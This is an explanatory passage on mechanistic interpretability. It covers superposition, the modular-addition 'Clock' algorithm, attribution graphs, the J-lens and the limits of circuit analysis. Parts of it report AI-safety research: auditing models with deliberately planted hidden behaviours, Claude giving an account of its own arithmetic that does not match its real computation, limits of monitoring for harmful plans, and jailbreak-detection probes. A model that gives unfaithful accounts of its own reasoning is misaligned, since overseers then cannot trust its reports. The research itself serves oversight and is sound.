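Superposition can occur in the residual stream that connects the neurons even if it is absent from the neurons themselves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons, which all write to a stream with only 4,096 numbers at each position. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so if most of the neurons contribute something different, their contributions must overlap.

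In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) defends this division for models that are well trained and close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In the triangle example, ReLU removed the interference because each reading neuron detected a single feature. If each of these neurons had to detect several features, some of the interference would pass to the next layer and accumulate. A model might correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this would probably use more resources than the sharing saved. The argument is theoretical, and measurements of how much interference real models tolerate would strengthen it.

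Crowding in the stream makes the connections between neurons hard to read, even if each neuron has a single clear function. The strength of a direct connection depends on the overlap between one neuron's output vector and another's input weights. Some overlap is unavoidable in a crowded stream, so two unrelated neurons may appear to be connected. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these accidental connections, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together. To examine connections individually, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether the effect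 was helpful.

### Dividing up the weights

Neurons and autoencoder features are both ways to divide up activations. Another option is to divide up the weights. Take the layer whose two neurons receive x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. With one row for each neuron, its weights are the sum of two simpler tables:

| | Full weights (x1, x2) | Piece 1 (x1, x2) | Piece 2 (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
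| Neuron 2 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |

Both neurons respond to both inputs, but piece 1 carries only x1 to them and piece 2 carries only x2. When x2 is zero, deleting piece 2 doesn't change the output. Weight decomposition searches for pieces like these in a trained network. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

An autoencoder feature describes something present in the activations, while a piece of the weights describes an operation the network performs on them. Pieces that add up to the full weights also leave out no part of the layer, whereas an autoencoder usually leaves some reconstruction error. But the method requires another round of training with an objective that researchers choose, so it could also produce artificial parts, and researchers still have to work out what each piece does.

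Linsefors uses the results of one such method, VPD, as evidence that neurons do not store many extra mechanisms in superposition. If they did, one would expect more active pieces in MLP layers than neurons, but VPD found fewer. The argument depends on VPD finding nearly all the pieces, including those the network seldom uses.

### What divides the two sides

Researchers disagree less about the measurements than about what they mean. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and their critics have not shown that strong activations usually lack a describable theme. A study of the 90% figure by inneratom-ai is still to come. Neurons can also be readable even when the residual stream is crowded, as Linsefors argues.

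Researchers disagree about how much weak activations matter. Cammarata thinks that researchers should mostly trust the range in which a neuron is naturally active, which makes its weak responses a minor matter. Ignoring them is reasonable when studying how a model usually predicts text, but less so when looking for rare behaviour, because an effect can be important without changing the average loss much. Researchers also disagree about where to begin. Goodfire's researchers want to study the network's own neurons and regard an autoencoder as a substitute for the real model. Supporters of learned features can reply that nothing in training favours giving each neuron a separate job, so the best parts to study may be combinations of neurons.

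Practical tests can compare the two approaches without settling what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open-weight models by what triggered them and what they contributed, with no further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer the models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately added to models through extra training. This last result may not carry over to behaviours that come from ordinary training.

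## Tracing a computation through a network

Even when a network's parts are well labelled, researchers trying to explain a behaviour still have to work out which parts produce it, in what order they act and what each contributes to the next. Then they have to show that the network really works this way, since it is easy to draw a plausible diagram that is wrong.

### Testing a claim about mechanism

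Correlations are the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recover a fact about the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a layer's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information inside networks. But a network may not use everything its activations contain. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a probe can detect information without revealing how the network uses it.

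Suppose we add a neuron h4 = ReLU(x1) to the counting network and give it an output weight of 0. A probe could read the first input perfectly from h4, even though the neuron has no effect on the output. Ablation shows this, because switching off h4 never changes the output.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. "Count, then cancel" implies that h2 subtracts two when its activation is 1. To test this, we can copy h2's value of 1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0). The output should fall from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, and it does. Ablation tests whether a part matters, and patching can also test what information the part carries because the new value comes from a known input.

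An activation and an answer can be correlated because both depend on the same input. If researchers keep the input fixed and alter one activation, any change in the answer must come from that alteration. This makes an intervention stronger evidence than a correlation, though it can still mislead. Ablating a part that the network normally uses may change nothing if the network has a backup for it. An intervention can also put the network into a state that no input produces, such as h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 together in the counting network. In a large network, an odd result from such a state may reveal little about normal operation.

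### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fullest accounts of a trained network's algorithm. The network was a small transformer with one layer, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 226,000 weights in total. The researchers trained it to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7 (120 − 113), using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It learned the method that Zhong and colleagues later named the Clock.

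The network first turns each number into a position on a circle. It places a at an angle of wa from a fixed starting point, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and records the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b. Adding 113 to a number moves its position round the circle exactly k times, back to where it was. The numbers 120 and 7 therefore share a position, and the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.

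The attention and MLP layers then multiply these values and combine the products, which gives the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c from 0 to 112:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the output weights can do this step with a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

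One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. This network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives each frequency's score for three candidate answers to 100 + 20. It weights all five equally, although the real network weights some more than others.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
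| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At frequency k = 14, the wrong answer 15 scores almost as high as the correct one. The other four frequencies separate them, because only the correct answer gets the top score at all five.

Nanda and colleagues worked out this algorithm after noticing that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to find which waves were present. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had much strength in the weights that encode the input numbers, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those.

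The researchers then looked at the weights that connect the neurons to the answers. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights almost perfectly, with an error of under 0.55%. When they combined the neurons' activations according to the cosine pattern for k = 14, they got roughly

44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The trigonometric identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The analysis did not force the coefficients to fit this pattern, so their close match to it is good evidence that the network computes the identity.

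Interventions supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did not. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers removed the ten patterns from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability (ln 113, or about 4.73).

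They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each a simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. This is a demanding test because the network has to run on the formulas instead of the neurons they describe. The other 79 neurons fitted such formulas less well, and the researchers left them unchanged.

Nanda and colleagues also used this account to explain a delayed jump in accuracy during training, which researchers call grokking. The network soon answered every training question correctly, but it did badly on other questions until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. By tracking the five frequencies, the researchers found that the algorithm had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. The jump came later, as a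 training rule that favours small weights removed the answers the network had memorised. The researchers could track the algorithm's formation only because they had already worked out which frequencies the finished network used.

This network is too large to understand one weight at a time, but its method can be written in a few lines of trigonometry. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that had learned to add numbers presented as pictures. The details can differ between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the transformers Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and eight frequencies.

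Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of training progress apply only to small networks on this one task. It also helped that mathematicians already knew the identities. Nobody has comparable formulas for what a language model does when it writes a poem or refuses a request.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing computations in a full-sized language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then offering to customers.

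The researchers first built a replacement model, which swaps the original model's MLP neurons for features that are easier to interpret. They found these features by training a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token, and its reconstruction error was about 22%.

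The replacement is therefore only a rough copy. In tests, the replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors by adding "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also take the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the copy produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

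An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected copy's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from one feature to another is

link = activation of the first feature × weight of the connection

A feature with an activation of 4 contributes 2 to the input of the next feature if the connection between them has a weight of 0.5. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total input, before the function that determines whether it becomes active.

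Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph to the nodes and links that most affect the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the graph accounted for everything feeding into its important nodes. The score was 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. A pruned graph can still contain tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group related features by hand, for example putting several features about Texas into a single box.

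A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers intervene in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is activation patching with features, and it is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. The graph also had direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was not the only one.

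### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add from text. When it adds 36 and 59, its attribution graph shows the calculation splitting into two main paths that run at the same time.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed into a feature that responds to this pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues compare features such as "6 and 9" to entries in a lookup table. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

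There is a mathematical reason for the lookup step. Suppose a single feature could detect directly that a sum ends in 5. It would have to be active for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Before its activation function, a feature's input is a sum of one amount for the first digit, f, and another for the second, g, so

f(6) + g(9) + f(7) + g(8) = f(6) + g(8) + f(7) + g(9)

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each digit and activates when the total is large enough. If it were active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, it would also be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, neither of which ends in 5. The model avoids this error by first recognising particular pairs of digits and then combining the results.

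Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path broke down but the size estimate remained mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. The first answer is consistent with the model adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the second doesn't fit the same pattern, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. So the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiments are good evidence that the paths are largely separate, but weaker evidence about the details within each one.

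The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also appeared in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This shows the feature has the same function in at least one very different setting.

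Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The traced computation also combines 6 and 9, but the graph contains no carrying. Instead, the model gets the tens digit from a rough estimate of the whole sum. The researchers had also traced the model's answer to the question as worded in this conversation and found the same kinds of features, so a change of wording does not explain the mismatch.

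Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. Training shaped the addition mechanism to produce correct answers, while the model learned to explain its working from explanations people had written. Someone who read only the model's account would get the right answer and a sensible method that the model did not use.

### How often tracing succeeds

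Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them what they judged to be "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, before checking it with interventions.

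Many failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to a feature active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified that option, because that depended on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

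Error nodes are another obstacle. In one case, a user scrambled the letters and capitals of a request for malicious software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had been trained mostly on ordinary text and imitated the model poorly on unusual text.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact, researchers may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but they have to guess which missing features to look for.

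Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. They suppressed one feature and recorded how much another changed. Across many pairs, the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence estimated from the graph. Predictions for whole patterns of activations were reasonably good one layer after an intervention, but errors accumulated over later layers. Many of the tests in the case studies were easy to pass because the researchers usually altered a group of features together and chose the range of layers where doing so had the largest effect.

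Other researchers can run similar tests. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that generates attribution graphs for popular models with publicly available weights.

### The J-lens and the J-space

An attribution graph takes considerable work and covers one prompt. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, gives a quicker but less detailed reading of what a model is computing. It turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later.

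If h is the residual stream at one position in that layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in h would alter the stream in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

This gives one table of numbers for each layer. To read a new activation, they compute

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

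W stands for the weights the model itself uses to turn its final layer into token scores. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging over many texts lets the lens pick up a concept that the model is using but does not name in its output. On a single prompt, an internal representation of a spider might affect the output only by making the model output "8", but across many texts its most typical effect is to make the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly to the intermediate layer, which works less well in early layers.

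Gurnee and colleagues tested this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens reading at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

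The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the exchange would insert the new answer instead of changing a step in the reasoning. To check this, the researchers compared exchanging the animals with exchanging the answers. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. The model was therefore using the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

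The J-space consists of the activations that a small number of J-lens directions, usually up to 25, can produce together. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but much of this kind of reasoning seems to depend on it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made a probe for each unstated concept without using the J-lens, and split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping concepts along the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping along the outside part, which was much larger, did so in only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the J-space. A probe that detects a concept from the whole activation may therefore rely mostly on information that the model hardly uses for this task.

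The J-space matters for some tasks and not for others, even when it contains the same word. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings whatever the question was. When they replaced it with "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so it must use some other representation of the language to write in it. It would have been wrong to assume from the J-lens reading that "Spanish" controlled the continuation.

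Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one theory from neuroscience makes a small amount of information available to many specialised brain processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note several close similarities between the two. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and their results about how it computes do not depend on the answer.

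The lens has limits. It shows only concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It also gives a list with no grammar, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the network the readings are mostly noise, and even in later layers some make no sense. A well-practised behaviour might also bypass the J-space, as writing in Spanish did, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues do not think monitoring it is enough to catch every harmful plan.

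### Turning activations into sentences

Sentences can express the relations that a list of words leaves out. To get a description in sentences, researchers can patch an activation into a prompt and have the model describe it. They can also train a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. Such a model is easy to check on similar examples, but it would be most valuable for questions whose answers nobody knows.

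Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method with a built-in check. One part of the system turns an activation into text, and another part tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information.

However, close reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Suppose the first part always wrote "winter" when the activation represented Texas, and the second part learned to turn "winter" back into the activation for Texas. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the text would mislead readers. A system that already writes good English is unlikely to develop such a crude code, but it could still add plausible details that barely affect the reconstruction. Gurnee and colleagues warn that free-text methods can produce claims with no basis in the activations.

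Researchers can also test a description by editing it. If it mentions Texas, they can change the word to "California", rebuild the activation from the edited text and put it into the model. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, this part of the description corresponds to something the model uses. A description can pass this test for one word and still be wrong about how the concepts are connected. The written descriptions that Karvonen and colleagues tested were weakest at describing connections.

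### What a traced computation establishes

A successful trace shows approximately how a network performs a particular task on the inputs that researchers examined. The network that adds modulo 113 is an unusually favourable case. It has only one task, anyone can test it on all 12,769 possible questions, and the five waves account for 95% of the variation in its scores.

The evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku covers much less. Ameisen and colleagues checked which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activate individual addition features, but they drew the graph for 36 + 59 from a single prompt. That graph holds attention patterns fixed and contains some error nodes. They can fairly conclude that the model solved this sum by combining a rough total with an exact last digit, and that it uses similar features for other sums of this size. The graph does not show how the model adds two ten-digit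 numbers, or whether a later version of Claude adds 36 and 59 the same way.

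## Whether partial findings add up to an account of the whole

Researchers have labelled many parts of today's language models and traced a few of their computations. These findings don't show that the models are transparent, or that finishing this work would make them so. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers publicly disagreed.

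A more careful argument for transparency would run as follows:

1. Researchers have found out what many parts of a network do and how some of them work together.
2. No incompatible description fits the evidence equally well.
3. Whatever the researchers have not described makes no difference to the question being asked.
4. The network's design is therefore transparent enough to answer that question.

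The first premise is true of some networks. Uniqueness and completeness, which the next two assert, are much harder to establish.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

To find a circuit, researchers often look for a small set of parts that can reproduce a behaviour when everything else is switched off. More than one set may pass this test. Suppose a network contains both of the tiny networks from earlier, each at half strength:

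output = ½·(h1 − 2·h2) + ½·(g1 + g2)

The neurons h1 and h2 count and cancel, as before. The neuron g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) detects x1 without x2, and g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) detects x2 without x1. An output above 0.25 means yes.

| x1 | x2 | Whole network | Only h1 and h2 | Only g1 and g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
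| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either pair of neurons gives the right answer on the four ordinary inputs, but only if both of its neurons are intact. One researcher could report that the network counts and cancels, another that it detects each input separately, and both could cite a successful ablation experiment. Each would have mistaken half of the design for the whole. The error shows at (2, 0), where the whole network answers yes and the counting circuit answers no.

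Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to check every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could support several interpretations of what its neurons computed. The researchers also started with candidate algorithms and used interventions to look for each one inside the network, and several incompatible algorithms passed this test.

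These were toy networks, and harder tasks might leave fewer rival accounts. Stricter tests can also rule some out. In the example above, a researcher who measured every neuron's contribution, instead of stopping at the first set that worked, would discover that both pairs are active. Nanda and colleagues ran demanding tests of this kind on the network that adds modulo 113, and it is hard to think of a rival account that would pass them. But few studies of large models are nearly as strict, and there are signs that large models have the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers can have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, and still change the model's information about it by editing another place.

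Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an account need not be unique if it predicts and controls a network's behaviour. That seems right for an engineer who can check a repair on the cases that matter. It is less reassuring for someone supervising the network, because rival accounts tend to differ on untested inputs.

### Feature lists that change with the seed

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the random seed used to train it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the seed. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each for one layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their features. Together, the two runs would contain about 223,000 different features, and a third would presumably add more.

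Two different feature lists can both be accurate. One might have a "red square" feature where the other has "red" and "square". But because the list can change with the random seed used in training, it is risky to draw conclusions from what a list lacks. If no feature for deceiving the user appears, the model may have no such feature, or a run with another seed might have produced one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a feature list as a useful way to divide up activations, not as an inventory of what the model uses.

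*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes autoencoders trained on transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In many settings, the features from these autoencoders scored about as well on automated tests of readability as features from trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well.

An autoencoder can find readable features even in a random network, because the network still processes real text and responds to the word "Texas" with a different pattern of activations than to "piano". The autoencoder can pick out the "Texas" pattern and a labeller can give it a good name, but that name describes the text, not anything the network has learned to do. Features from trained models can still be meaningful. Swapping Texas features for California ones inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its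 answer from Austin to Sacramento, and no experiment like that would work on random weights. But a high average readability score is poor evidence of having found the network's working parts, and the researchers recommend random networks as a routine comparison.

### What the descriptions leave out

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured completeness directly, using artificial activations built from a known list of features. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

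Both numbers can be true because some features can contribute more to the reconstruction than others. Suppose there are 100 features. Eight are common and contribute 9 units of variation each, and the other 92 are rare and contribute 0.3 units each, for a total of just under 100 units. An autoencoder that finds only the eight common features accounts for 72% of the variation but misses 92% of the features.

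In October 2026 Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of a leading model. Hilton was responding to Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, which Hilton thought gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Both criticisms appeared in an MIT Technology Review article, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises.

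Hilton's figure can be reconciled with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because the two are percentages of different things. Cammarata was counting neurons that a person could label, while Hilton's "inner workings" presumably include how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to write a proof or decide whether to refuse a request. There is no agreed unit for measuring those workings, so 0.01% is better read as an expert's judgement that almost everything remains to be done than as a measurement. Potts's "hunch" is now partly out of date, because Tigges and colleagues published their measurements three weeks later. The other half of the criticism has held up better, since Cammarata accepts, according to *Media Monitor*, that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

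There may also be no short account to find. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody keeps the whole design of an airliner in mind either. Engineers divide it into systems and look up the details. That would work for a network only if it divided up in a similar way, and nothing in training guarantees that it does.

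### A 99.9% account of a million parts

Suppose researchers had correctly explained 99.9% of a network's million parts, far more than anyone has done for a language model. A thousand parts would remain unexplained. A dangerous behaviour can depend on a single part, as with the extra neuron h3, which added 100 to the output when x1 passed 10. Even if such a behaviour typically needed ten parts, the unexplained parts could contain a hundred such behaviours.

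The parts behind a rare behaviour are much more likely than others to be among the unexplained thousand. Researchers learn what a part does from examples of its activity, so they explain the frequently active parts first, and a part that becomes active once in a billion tokens will be among the last. If the thousand were a random sample, the chance that a ten-part circuit included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, but the chance is higher for a circuit behind a rare behaviour.

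Rare behaviour can matter a great deal in a popular product. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million and has a hundred million conversations a day, it will do so about a hundred times a day.

### Testing the tools on a microprocessor

A method's mistakes are easiest to catch when somebody already knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the tools of brain research to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early video games. Engineers had designed the chip, so its workings were already known. A simulation also let the researchers record all 3,510 of its transistors perfectly, far more than anyone can do with a brain.

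"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulated chip, removing one transistor at a time to see which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. But the chip's transistors make up simple circuits that add, store or move numbers, and each game uses these circuits in its own way. From the removals alone, a brain researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor.

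Correlations were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although no transistor was there to represent brightness. A search for patterns shared by many transistors did find the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations. None of the analyses recovered how the chip processes information, which any textbook on the 6502 explains.

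Ablation and correlation are also standard tools for studying neural networks, so the warning applies here too. But interpretability researchers have better options, such as activation patching and replacing neurons with formulas, which would have quickly ruled out the idea that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The experiment is therefore a stronger objection to labelling parts by what breaks without them than to interpretability in general. It is also a good reason to test every method on systems with a known design, as Korznikov and colleagues did with autoencoders.

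### How hard it is to search for circuits

A layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² subsets, or about 10¹⁵⁴, which is too many to test one by one. A clever method might avoid most of that work, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many versions of the task, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are NP-hard or worse. Unless P equals NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Many of the problems stay hard even if the researcher accepts an approximate answer.

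Some weaker questions are easy. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that works and contains at least one part it cannot do without. The empty circuit fails and the whole network succeeds, so if the researcher adds parts in any fixed order, at some point one more part must turn failure into success. The researcher can find such a point by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes about 20 tests for a million parts. But the resulting circuit may contain hundreds of thousands of parts that do nothing useful.

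These theorems describe the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse than those in the proofs. Researchers did find the five frequencies in the addition network, for example. But the theorems undermine any general claim that a fast tool will find the smallest circuit for any behaviour. In practice researchers use shortcuts, and they seldom know how far a shortcut's answer is from the best one.

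### Whether partial accounts are useful

A partial account may still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. They compared linear probes on the raw activations with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the feature-based probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

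They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds. Some were harmful requests with new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information that mattered. The autoencoders helped the team notice accidental differences in formatting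 between the harmful and harmless prompts.

Other results were similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods performed as well as autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor data. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford University's website, describes training autoencoders as more art than science and notes that they perform worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and steer concepts.

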